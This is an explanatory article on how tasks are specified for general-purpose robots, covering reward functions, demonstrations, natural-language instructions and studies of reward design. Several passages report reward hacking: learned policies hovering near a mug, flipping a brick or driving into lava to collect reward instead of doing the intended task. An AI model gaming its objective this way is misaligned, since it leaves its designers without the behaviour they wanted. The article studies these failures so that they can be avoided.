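# Specifying tasks for general-purpose robots: engineered rewards and natural-language instructions

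## What it means to specify a task for a robot

*Task specification* means whatever conveys to a robot, or to the process that trains it, which behaviour people want. It is hardly an issue for a factory arm that repeats one motion all day, because an engineer programs the motion once. A general-purpose robot, one that would do many jobs in homes, hospitals or warehouses, would encounter objects and rooms that its makers never saw, and the person who wants the job done is usually not a programmer. *Bridging Language and Action*, a 2024 survey by Yao, Zhou and colleagues of robots that act on language, lists hand-written control rules, remote operation and reward engineering among the traditional ways to instruct a robot, but all of these need an expert.

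There are two main ways to specify a task for a robot. An engineer can write a *reward function*, a rule that gives a number to each step of the robot's behaviour, and train the robot to get a high total. Or a user can give an instruction in ordinary words to a robot that has already learned to act on sentences. In *The Task Specification Problem*, Agrawal (2022) argued that the main obstacle to something like a robot butler is how humans transfer their knowledge to robots, rather than the learning algorithms or the hardware.

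### The control loop

A learned controller runs a robot arm in a loop. It computes motor commands from camera and joint-sensor readings, the arm moves, and the sensors supply new readings. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, stress that this loop is closed, meaning that each action influences what the robot perceives next, which influences the next action. If a gripper closes a centimetre to the left of a mug's handle and nudges the mug, the next command has to account for the mug's new position. By contrast, language and vision models mostly learned from fixed datasets, where a model's output does not alter the next example.

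A robot's *policy* is the function, usually a neural network, that maps its observations and any instruction to its next actions. In symbols, $a_t = \pi(o_t, \ell)$, where $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$, $\ell$ the instruction and $a_t$ the action.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a representative policy of about five billion parameters from the company Physical Intelligence. It is a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a policy that maps images and an instruction to robot actions. It takes in up to four camera images (a front view, one view from each wrist and sometimes a rear view), the positions of the robot's joints and a prompt. It outputs commands for the joints or for the hand, which a simple feedback controller turns into motion. Most of the company's robots run at 50 commands a second, but its pair of UR5e arms, which are longer and much heavier, run at 20.

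A network of that size takes more than 20 milliseconds to run, and π0.7's training allows for delays of up to 240 milliseconds. The policy therefore outputs several future motor commands at once, in a short sequence called an *action chunk*. π0.7 produces 50 commands, and the robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before switching to a new chunk. At 50 commands a second, that is 0.3 or 0.5 seconds of motion. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark of how well VLAs withstand changes in hardware set-up, describes this arrangement as two clocks. For the policy OpenVLA-OFT at 20 commands a second, the arm carries out one action every 50 milliseconds, while the network runs once every eight actions, or every 400 milliseconds.

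A robot can run slower than its nominal command rate. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) describes a small arm whose policy takes in two camera views, six joint and gripper readings and an instruction, and outputs ten joint targets at a time. At the nominal 30 commands a second, each set would cover a third of a second. Bench tests measured only 18.5 to 19.9 commands a second, because camera capture, preprocessing, communication and running the network all take time. The planned commands therefore depend on one look at the scene for a noticeable fraction of a second, and a changed instruction has no effect until the next set.

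### Two ways to train a policy

*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error. The robot, or a simulated copy of it, acts, the reward function scores each step, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make behaviour with a high total reward more likely. The goal is to maximise the expected sum $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. A *sparse reward* comes only on success. It is easy to define, but a robot that acts at random may rarely succeed and so learns slowly. A *dense reward* comes at every step for partial progress. It guides learning better but takes a good deal of engineering for each new task.

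*Behaviour cloning* trains a policy without a reward. People perform the task, usually by steering the robot remotely, while a computer records the observations and commands. Training adjusts the policy so that its commands match the recorded ones as closely as possible. This is supervised learning, like training an image classifier on labelled photographs. At 50 commands a second, a ten-second demonstration yields 500 pairs of observation and command.

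Behaviour cloning measures how closely the robot's actions match the recording, not whether the task succeeded, so it depends on the people who made the recording having done the task properly.

### One mug, three specifications

Take the task "put the mug on the shelf".

As a sparse reward function, it might read: 1 if the mug stands upright on the shelf and the gripper has let go, otherwise 0. A dense version could be

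$$r_t = -w_1\, d(\text{gripper}, \text{mug}) - w_2\, d(\text{mug}, \text{shelf}) + w_3\,[\text{success}],$$

where $d$ is a distance, the bracket is 1 on success and 0 otherwise, and an engineer picks the weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$. A simulator can supply these distances exactly, because it holds the coordinates of every object. On a real robot somebody has to build a way of estimating them from camera images.

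The same task can be specified with demonstrations, which are recordings of a person repeatedly steering the arm to the mug, closing the gripper, lifting the mug, carrying it to the shelf and letting go, with the mug starting in different places. The recordings contain no statement of the goal. If the operator always happened to use the left end of the shelf, it is unclear from the data whether the left end matters.

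The instruction "Put the mug on the shelf" is quick to produce and anyone can edit it, but it doesn't specify which mug to move if there are two, where on the shelf to put it, which way the handle should point, or how to grip it. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of "make breakfast", which for one user implies fried eggs, toast and orange juice, and for another idlis with sambar and a tumbler of filter coffee. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Toward General-Purpose Robots via Foundation Models*, add that the people who give instructions often have a limited grasp of what the robot can perceive and do. Following an instruction also requires a policy that already connects "mug" with certain pixels and "put" with certain motions, and the instruction alone cannot train that policy.

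### Training signal and run-time selection

A specification can supply the *training signal*, which pushes the policy towards some behaviours and away from others while it learns. It can also *select* which behaviour a policy performs at run time, when the policy is capable of several.

Engineered rewards and demonstrations are both used to train a robot's policy. The engineer could delete the reward function after training and the robot would act exactly as before, because the policy does not take the reward as an input. An instruction mainly selects which task the trained policy performs. With the same mug in view, the same network should lift it onto the shelf after one sentence and put it in the sink after another. Instructions also play some part in training, since they label the demonstrations, but the training signal comes from the recorded motions.

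Yao and colleagues organise their survey around much the same division. They point out that a reinforcement learning system might use language to shape its reward function or to condition its policy directly, and that the usual sorting of methods by algorithm hides this difference. Language can therefore also provide the training signal, if a model converts it into a score.

Engineered rewards and instructions therefore differ mainly in how much work it takes to add a task. An engineered reward requires someone to write a new function and train again, while an instruction requires only a new sentence, though the policy may fail to carry it out. A policy that follows instructions still needs a training signal, and the alternative to an engineered reward for that purpose is demonstrations. The approaches can also be combined. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 partly on episodes that an earlier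 model had generated during its reinforcement learning, so a prompt can now elicit behaviour that was first learned from a reward.

### What to do and how to do it

In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) distinguish *What-level* instructions, which name the task, from *How-level* instructions, which specify how to do a task already chosen. For example, "put the carrot on the plate" is a What-level instruction, and "grasp the carrot by its green end" is a How-level one. For the mug, a How-level instruction might be "take it by the handle and come in from the left, because there is a vase on the right".

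Formally they write an instruction as a pair, $\ell = (\ell^{\text{what}}, \ell^{\text{how}})$. The What part covers which object to handle and what to do with it. The How part covers everything else that can help: the path, where to grasp or place, facts about the scene. An accurate How-level instruction has to add something that the robot cannot get from its cameras and the task name alone, which they express as

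$$I(A^{*}; L^{\text{how}} \mid O, L^{\text{what}}) > 0.$$

Even when the observation $O$ and the task $L^{\text{what}}$ are known, the How-level words $L^{\text{how}}$ provide further information about an action $A^{*}$ that accomplishes the task. A policy that uses this information should succeed at least as often with the extra words as without them. Park and colleagues found that current VLAs mostly fail this test.

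The boundary between the levels is partly a convention. "Put the mug on the left end of the shelf" could be a more specific task or guidance on how to place the mug. Park and colleagues count the choice between the near and far half of a towel as How-level. The distinction is still useful because a robot can do the right task every time and ignore anything it is told about how to do it.

### What counts as new

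A policy *generalises* when it succeeds in conditions that its training did not include. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) classify the ways conditions can differ in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*. They define a task as a range of starting situations, an instruction, and a success function that returns 1 or 0 for a whole attempt. They then change one detail of a base task at a time and check whether this alters the starting images, the wording of the instruction, the motions an expert would make, or some combination of these. This gives 22 axes of variation, though six broader kinds are enough for most purposes.

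| What is new | Example with the mug | Nearest axes in Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Object positions | The mug stands at the other end of the counter | Object poses |
| Objects | A tin cup of a shape absent from the training data | New object, morphed objects |
| Scenes | Another kitchen, with other lighting, more clutter or a higher shelf | Visual scene, interacting scene |
| Phrasings | "Set the mug up on the shelf" | Language rephrase |
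| Tasks | "Turn the mug upside down" | Action verbs |
| Embodiments | A different arm or gripper | Robot embodiment |

An *embodiment* is a particular robot body, with its arms, grippers, joints and cameras. Some of the six kinds are more demanding than others. A new phrasing changes only the words, so the old motion still works. A mug in a new position needs a different reach, and a new verb may need a motion that nobody has demonstrated. *X2Real* (2026), a simulation benchmark, uses a similar list: objects, environments, language instructions, task configurations and embodiments.

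Claims about general-purpose robots often concern only one kind of generalization. *π0.5* (2025) ran all its experiments in surroundings absent from the training data, ending with three real homes. This is strong evidence about new scenes but much weaker evidence about new tasks. *LocoManiLab* (2026), a comparison of twelve policies for humanoid robots that move about and handle objects, shows how much results can differ between kinds. XR-1, the policy with the best results on unseen tasks, succeeded in 80.2% of trials on tasks from its training and 25.2% on unseen ones. The benchmark's "unseen scene" trials change both the task and the room, so a low score there cannot be attributed to the room alone.

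What counts as "new" also depends on the training data, which are hard to survey for a large policy. *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs* (2026) raises the question of how much a robot is generalising when it does the dishes in a new kitchen. It may not be generalising much if the data already included many kitchens with the same sort of sink. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that the breadth of π0.7's training data makes it hard to quantify how novel a test instruction is.

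### Task specification as a measure of progress

In 2021 Bommasani and colleagues defined task specification in a way that favours rewards, as the process of turning a person's description of a task into a quantitative measure of the robot's completion and progress, such as a reward function. Engineers could use this measure to optimise behaviour, diagnose failures and decide when to ask a human for feedback. The description might be a goal state, a sentence, a video of a person, a ranking of attempts or a correction.

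They wrote that reliably turning descriptions into reward signals that work in new tasks and surroundings was still an open problem. They suggested a model trained on broad language and vision data that would take any sentence and any current observation and return a reward. A year later, *VIMA* (2022) still called task specification "a central and open problem in robot learning", this time because tasks often had incompatible interfaces, so a system built for one did not work for another.

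A policy that acts on instructions avoids part of the 2021 problem because it maps the sentence to motor commands without having to compute a measure of progress. Checking whether the mug is on the shelf still requires such a measure, which is why Gao and colleagues include a success function alongside the instruction in their definition of a task. Models trained to measure progress now exist, but researchers are still testing whether they transfer. *RoboValue* (2026) tests this by keeping the task goals fixed and either switching the robot to a two-armed UR5e or changing the surroundings, using 500 surface materials, 13 lighting set-ups and up to 20 irrelevant objects.

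## How a reward function is written and tuned

An engineer writing a reward function usually starts with the success test, which turns "put the mug on the shelf" into measurements. In a simulator, the test might require the mug's base to be within 5 cm of a chosen spot on the shelf, its axis to be within ten degrees of vertical, and both gripper fingers to be clear of the mug. The engineer has to choose these numbers because the instruction doesn't specify them. *Meta-World* (2019), a benchmark of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm, includes a similar task called "shelf-place", whose success test requires only that the object be within 7 cm of its target.

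### Why success alone is rarely enough

The simplest reward is a sparse one based on this test alone. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) used one for moving blocks, with a reward of 0 when the block was within 5 cm of its goal and −1 at every other step.

Reinforcement learning can only favour better behaviour if some attempts score higher than others. Suppose an untrained policy's random motion brings the gripper to the mug in one attempt in 20. One in 50 of those attempts grips the mug, one in 100 of those carries it to the shelf, and one in 10 of those sets it down upright. Then one attempt in a million succeeds. If only success is rewarded and each attempt lasts ten seconds, a single robot would take about 116 days, on average, to earn its first reward. Simulation shortens this time, but each further stage in the task multiplies it.

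Some methods can learn from a reward given only for success. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) treats a failed attempt as a success at a different task. If the block ended up in the wrong place, the algorithm treats that place as the goal. A simulated arm learned to push, slide, and pick and place objects this way, while ordinary reinforcement learning failed. The pick-and-place experiments relied on favourable starting positions, and *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* found that the method always failed at that task without them. According to *Curiosity-Driven Multi-Criteria Hindsight Experience Replay* (2019), the method also fails at stacking several blocks, because a finished stack looks very different from anything that random motion produces.

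### Adding dense terms

The more common remedy is a dense reward. A fuller version of the earlier one for the mug might be

$$r_t = w_1\,c(\text{gripper},\text{mug}) + w_2\,h_t + w_3\,h_t\,c(\text{mug},\text{shelf}) + w_4\,[\text{success}] - w_5\,\lVert a_t - a_{t-1}\rVert^2.$$

Here $c$ is a closeness score that is 1 when two things touch and falls steadily to 0 at half a metre. The grasp term $h_t$ is 1 while the gripper holds the mug and 0 otherwise. The third term covers both lifting and carrying, since the shelf is higher than the counter. Multiplying by $h_t$ means the robot gets no reward for batting the mug towards the shelf. The last term keeps the motion smooth by penalising abrupt changes from one motor command to the next.

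The published reward for shelf-place has much the same structure. While the object is more than 5 cm from its target, the robot earns up to 1 point per step for having its fingers well placed around the object and the object near the target. Once the hand is within 2.5 cm of the object and has raised it more than 1 cm, the robot earns a further 1 to 6 points, depending on how near the object is to the target. When the object is within 5 cm of the target, the robot earns a flat 10 points per step. The reward also includes penalties for hitting the shelf. Because an unfinished task earns less than 7 points per step, the robot gains by finishing early. However, it earns the 10 points whether or not the gripper has let go of the object.

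Engineers often try to make the success term dominate, so that the dense terms guide learning without deciding the final behaviour. *Robot Learning with Sparsity and Scarcity* (2025) describes a robot that digs objects out of granular material. The robot receives a reward of 800 for retrieving the object, plus 20 times the change in $1/(d+0.1)$ at each step, where $d$ is the distance from gripper to object. These changes add up to at most 200, a quarter of the success reward. Without such a ceiling, the balance is harder to predict because it depends on what the policy learns to do. *Multi-log grasping using reinforcement learning and virtual visual servoing* (2023) reports the balance for a crane that picks up logs, which could be measured only after training. The success term supplied 92% of the total reward, the guiding terms 10% and the energy penalty −2%.

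### When hovering earns more than placing

Suppose the engineer of the mug reward picks $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = w_3 = 0.2$ and $w_4 = 100$, with $w_5$ small enough that the smoothness penalty totals a few points at most. An attempt lasts up to 500 steps, or ten seconds at 50 commands a second, and ends early on success. The gripper starts half a metre from the mug, which is half a metre from the shelf. Reaching the mug takes 50 steps, and gripping, carrying and releasing it takes another 150. Without discounting, the total rewards for three behaviours are as follows.

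| Term | Place the mug | Hover beside the mug | Hold the mug at the shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper close to mug | 175 | 475 | 475 |
| Mug in the gripper | 30 | 0 | 90 |
| Held mug close to shelf | 15 | 0 | 75 |
| Success | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Smoothness | −5 | −1 | −5 |
| Total | 315 | 474 | 635 |

A robot that does the job properly earns the least. After four seconds it stops collecting a point per step for being near the mug, and 100 points do not make up for the loss. Holding the mug at the shelf forever earns the most, but the learning algorithm would probably find hovering near the mug first, since that doesn't require a grasp.

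Raising the success weight to 500 fixes this, because placing the mug then earns 715. But if somebody later extends the time limit to 20 seconds, holding the mug earns 1,335 and the problem returns.

Similar failures occur in real projects. In one case from *RDA* (2026), a robot arm learned to grasp a charger, lift it and bring it to the socket, but then stopped there until time ran out. This was probably because the dense reward levelled off near the socket, so the last movement added almost no reward. *Into My Arms* (2026), on a robot that carries objects and people, reports that when the reward for precise placement came at every step, the robot rushed to the goal to collect it for longer and placed the object less precisely. The reward for returning to the rest posture also had to require that the object was still at its goal, because otherwise the robot could push the object aside while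 retreating and still collect the reward.

### Potential-based shaping

*Reward shaping* means adding extra rewards to guide learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that cannot change which policy is best. The engineer chooses a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state $s$ that says how promising it is, and adds to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

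$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The robot gains when it moves to a more promising state and loses when it moves back.

To see why this is safe, add up the discounted extra rewards over $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The sum telescopes because the first step contributes $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and the terms for every later state cancel in the same way. With $\gamma$ below 1 and a bounded potential, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, which leaves only $-\Phi(s_0)$. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so shaping shifts every policy's expected total by the same amount, and the best policy remains the best. If attempts end after finitely many steps, the engineer has to set the potential of the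 final state to zero. Otherwise, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remains in the sum and depends on where the attempt ended.

In the mug example, the engineer could turn the three dense terms into a potential, $\Phi = c(\text{gripper},\text{mug}) + 0.2\,h + 0.2\,h\,c(\text{mug},\text{shelf})$. With $\gamma = 1$, hovering now earns one point on arrival and nothing afterwards. Holding the mug at the shelf brings the total to 1.4, and placing it there still earns the 100 for success.

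*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse: any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless the engineer knows more about that environment. Even leaving out the factor $\gamma$ matters. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) analyses the plain difference $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ under discounting. The terms then cancel only partly, and the infinite sum is

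$$-\Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi(s_t),$$

so the robot earns a little for every step it spends in a promising state. The digging robot and *Into My Arms* both use plain differences of this kind, which telescope exactly only without discounting. The distortion is limited, though. The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{t-1}$ add up to 1, so the second term is an average of the potential over time and can't exceed its highest value. A large enough payment for success, received soon enough, outweighs it.

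Potential-based shaping does not guarantee fast learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, it has the same effect as starting the learner with particular estimates of how much reward each action will bring. Shaping can therefore speed up learning or slow it down, depending on how good those estimates are. For example, if the potential is the straight-line distance from mug to shelf, it may draw the mug to the underside of the shelf, and the policy then has to unlearn this. Shaping also does not fix flaws in the underlying reward. If the success test accepts a mug lying on its side, the best policy may still leave it that way.

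### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

The standard reward function in reinforcement learning is *Markov*, meaning that it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks have no such reward. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of four directions will do. Another is to use each action in exactly one state, in an environment with two states and two actions. A reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal must make both actions optimal in both states, so the two unacceptable policies are optimal as well.

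The limit depends on what the state includes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points to later work by Abel and colleagues that resolves a counterexample by constructing a richer state. In the grid example, the state would only need to record the direction of the first move. The smoothness term in the mug reward already requires the state to include the previous command. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) extends the analysis to tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does.

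Getting a mug onto a shelf is easy to express as a reward, so these results are not the main obstacle for most household tasks. Another theorem by Abel and colleagues is more relevant to a robot that has to work in many homes. It shows that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, even when the environments share the same states and actions. The designer may therefore need to know exactly where the robot will operate.

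### Tuning by trial and error

Textbooks tend to treat the reward as given. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines how researchers design one. It reviews 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving and studies ten in detail, largely through correspondence with their authors. All eight author teams that described their design process had used trial and error. They wrote down a weighted sum, trained a policy, looked at what it did, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied. Only one of the ten papers fully stated its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an attempt.

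The resulting rewards had serious flaws. For nine of the ten papers, Knox and colleagues could calculate the total reward for a drive that crashes halfway and for a car that stays parked. In seven, the crash scored higher. They also calculated the crash rate above which staying parked would score higher than driving. For all nine rewards, that rate was at least as high as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver, although one reward was for a racing game.

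Knox and colleagues argue that if a heavy crash penalty would teach a beginner policy never to move, an engineer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the policy improves. This keeps the task definition separate from shaping, the help given during learning. Thirteen of the 19 publications clearly included shaping terms, such as a reward for staying near the centre of the lane. Eight of those were among the ten studied in detail, and none of the eight explicitly separated shaping from the true reward.

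Tuning a reward by trial and error can also fit it to one learning algorithm and one training set-up. Booth and colleagues (2023) later examined this risk in experiments. Knox and colleagues consider trial and error legitimate for adjusting a separate shaping term, or when watching the robot changes the designer's mind about what the task is.

Their survey covers only driving, but Meta-World's designers followed a similar process for robot arms. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Meta-World+* that the designers first wrote one reward for picking up an object and placing it past a wall, then removed steps to suit other tasks. For some tasks, optimising the adapted reward never produced a policy with a high success rate. The designers then wrote a second set of 50 mostly distinct rewards. When a task proved hard to learn, they could add terms until PPO, a standard reinforcement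 learning algorithm, reached the performance they wanted. After 20 million steps on each task, PPO succeeded about 90% of the time on at least 45 of the 50.

The choice between the two sets greatly affected results. On a group of ten tasks, a method called PaCo succeeded 26.2% of the time with the old rewards and 73.6% with the new ones. An earlier comparison had mixed the two sets without disclosure. It reported 71.8% for Soft Modularization and 88.7% for a newer method, MOORE, but the first figure came from the old rewards and the second from the new ones. When McLean and colleagues ran both methods on the new rewards, Soft Modularization scored 84.9% and MOORE 83.2%. They attribute much of the difference between the reward sets to scale. In the pick-and-place task, the old reward reached about 1,200 per step on success, while the new rewards stay between 0 and 10.

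### Measuring whether a reward matches its designer's wishes

Training a policy to find out what a reward encourages is slow. It is quicker to take a few recorded or imagined attempts, have a person rank them, and check whether the reward ranks them the same way. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this into a score, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*:

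$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs of attempts that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Potential-based shaping does not change the score as long as the attempts in each pair share the same distribution of starting states and there is no time limit.

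For the mug, the designer would presumably rank placing it first, holding it at the shelf second and hovering third. The badly weighted reward ranks holding first, hovering second and placing last. It agrees with the designer on one pair and disagrees on two, so the score is $(1-2)/3 \approx -0.33$. Raising the success weight to 500 raises the score to 1, which the engineer can calculate without training anything. However, the score only covers behaviours that somebody thought to include, so an engineer who never imagined hovering would not discover that flaw this way.

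In the 2025 user study, 11 people with reinforcement learning experience chose between pairs of ready-made reward functions for a small grid game about finding food and water. To stand in for an expert's opinion, the researchers ranked 12 recorded attempts by the game's performance measure and showed participants the ranking. Participants chose the reward function that trained the better policy 65% of the time without the score, 93% with it, and 95% when they also had a chart comparing the rankings. Their average mental workload rating fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale with the score, and to 1.83 when the chart was added.

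Choosing between two finished rewards is much easier than writing one. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, therefore asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. All of them could see the total reward for each attempt in 15 pairs that an expert had judged, and six also saw the score. Policies trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of trials on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but its size is very uncertain because so few people took part. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points.

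Participants who had the score also reported a 30% lower workload, but they still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it. Because tuning was still so laborious, Muslimani and colleagues then developed a version of the score that a computer can optimise directly to learn the reward from the expert's judgements.

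## Why a policy trained on an engineered reward is narrow

Suppose an engineer has tuned the mug reward until a simulated arm reliably puts the mug on the shelf. The trained policy will probably fail with a wine glass or in another kitchen, and nobody can ask it to put the mug in the sink instead. The policy does not use the reward while it acts, so the reward can make it narrow only through its effect on training. The narrowness has four possible causes: the reward's terms may refer to particular objects, the engineer may have tuned the reward to one algorithm, the reward may be correct only in situations that the engineer considered, or the policy may lack an input for other requests.

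### Reward terms that refer to particular objects

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm made no progress when it was rewarded only for success. From ordinary starting positions, it learned the whole task only when the reward covered every stage.

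| Stage | Reward | What the reward measures | Problem for the mug task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | Up to 0.125 | Distance from the point where the fingertips meet to the first brick | Someone has to choose a point on the mug, such as the handle |
| Grasping | 0.25 | Whether the brick is at least 3 cm above the table | A mug that starts on a thick book counts as grasped |
| Carrying | 0.25 to 0.5 | Distance from the held brick to its place on the second brick | There is no second brick |
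| Stacking | 1 | Whether the bricks are stacked | The task needs a new success test |

The 3 cm rule works because a brick on that table can be that high only if the arm is holding it, which is true of this set-up but not of grasping in general. The simulator also supplied the exact position and orientation of both bricks, which Popov and colleagues acknowledge might require extra instruments on a real robot. The resulting policy stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions, but little of the reward would carry over to a mug.

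An engineer can avoid measuring coordinates by training a network to recognise success. In *MT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues (2021) did this for a group of real robot arms. A user without technical training showed the system examples of a finished task, along with near misses, such as food lying beside a plate instead of on it. The network then classified the last camera image of each attempt as a success or failure, and the robot received a reward of 1 or 0. Training the network still took about 5,000 labelled images per task.

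Object-specific reward terms therefore make each new task a lot of work to add. They don't prevent a policy from handling an unfamiliar mug, provided that its training included enough different mugs and the reward function had access to each one's location.

### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

An engineer who adjusts a reward until one algorithm succeeds, as Meta-World's designers did with PPO, may end up with a reward that works poorly with another algorithm. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) measured how common this is in a small grid game called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the agent's score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. It cannot eat while thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. A reward function for this game is four numbers, one for each combination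 of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 of these reward functions with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, and ranked the functions by the agents' true scores. They ranked the functions again after changing the discount factor or the learning rate, which sets how fast the agent updates its estimates. How well a reward function worked depended on these settings. The correlations between rankings were only 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They also compared four algorithms on 107 reward functions written by people, and found correlations between −0.08 and 0.25. Agents trained on one of these functions earned an average total score of 232,055 with an algorithm called DDQN and 107 with another called A2C.

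The 107 functions came from a study of 30 people with reinforcement learning experience at four US research universities. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. The researchers then retrained agents on every reward function the participants had tried, using standard versions of three algorithms. Of 22 participants who had tried several functions and submitted one that was valid in at least the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had rejected a function that did much better than their final choice with at least one algorithm. This is a fairly lenient test for overfitting, because a participant might never have used the algorithm with which the rejected function did better.

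The results across different layouts matter more for narrowness. Participants were supposed to write a reward that worked wherever the food and water were. When these were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards were valid, meaning that the best policy under the reward also achieved the best true score. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% were valid. One participant gave 0.5 points per step for being hungry but not thirsty. With the food far away, the best policy under that reward was to stay at the water and never eat. This is the same mistake as rewarding a robot for hovering beside a mug. Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by judging how good each situation was, without working out how the rewards would add up.

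About half of the experts wrote an invalid reward for a grid game, which is more worrying because a grid game is much simpler than a robot. However, most of the overfitting in these experiments affects retraining. A reward that works with only one algorithm is hard for other researchers to use, but it does not necessarily make the original algorithm's policy any narrower.

Tuning each reward separately can, however, make it hard to train one policy on many tasks. *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Advantage Weighting* (2020) noted that the scale of Meta-World's early rewards harmed training even on single tasks and made results more sensitive to an algorithm's settings. When McLean and colleagues trained one policy on all 50 tasks, PaCo succeeded 18.6% of the time with the old rewards and 58.4% with the new ones. Similar scales across tasks probably help because the learner can then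 predict future reward more accurately. Engineers can fix this cause of narrowness by rescaling the rewards.

### Rewards that are correct only where the designer looked

*Reward hacking* means scoring highly on the written reward without doing what its author wanted. Popov and colleagues encountered it while designing their brick-stacking reward. In one version, the arm flipped the brick over instead of picking it up, because the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick. In another, the arm held the brick without stacking it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. DeepMind (2020) attributes such behaviour to a misspecified task rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm.

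These failures appeared during development, where the designers could see and fix them. Other mistakes have no effect until the surroundings change. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. She doesn't consider lava, and the robot later drives into some. The paper proposes treating the written reward as evidence about what she wanted, and trusting it only in the kind of environment she wrote it for.

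Formally, the reward for a whole attempt $\xi$ is $w^\top\phi(\xi)$, where $\phi$ lists features of the attempt, such as its length or the number of collisions, and $w$ gives their weights. The engineer's true weights are $w^*$, but she writes $\tilde w$ while thinking of a training environment $\tilde M$. The method assumes that she is more likely to write weights that produce good behaviour there:

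$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big).$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average of the features when a robot follows $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$, and $\beta$ measures how good the engineer is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible set of true weights:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)}{Z(w^*)}\,P(w^*),$$

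where $Z(w^*)$ adds up the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written.

Suppose the engineer tested her mug reward in a kitchen without vases. The robot could not hit a vase whatever it did, so the weight on vase collisions cancels out of the formula. The probabilities for that weight stay as they were before she wrote the reward. The lack of a penalty for hitting vases is therefore no evidence that she is happy for the robot to hit them.

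The robot also has to plan cautiously. Say the direct route to the shelf earns 5 points but knocks a vase, while a detour earns 4. If the reward's weight on knocking the vase is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10, the direct route earns −5, 5 or 15 in total. The average is 5, so a robot that maximises the average takes the direct route. A robot that maximises the worst case compares −5 with 4 and takes the detour.

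Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on grid maps, with no lava on the training map and lava on 5% of the test map. Their method entered lava less often than a robot that took the reward literally, even when the robot had only 50 raw sensor features and no label for lava. The method did less well when a classifier first sorted every square into one of the familiar terrain types. A drawback of such caution is that the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. The method also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of suitable features, and it has to solve planning problems repeatedly, which is hard in complex environments.

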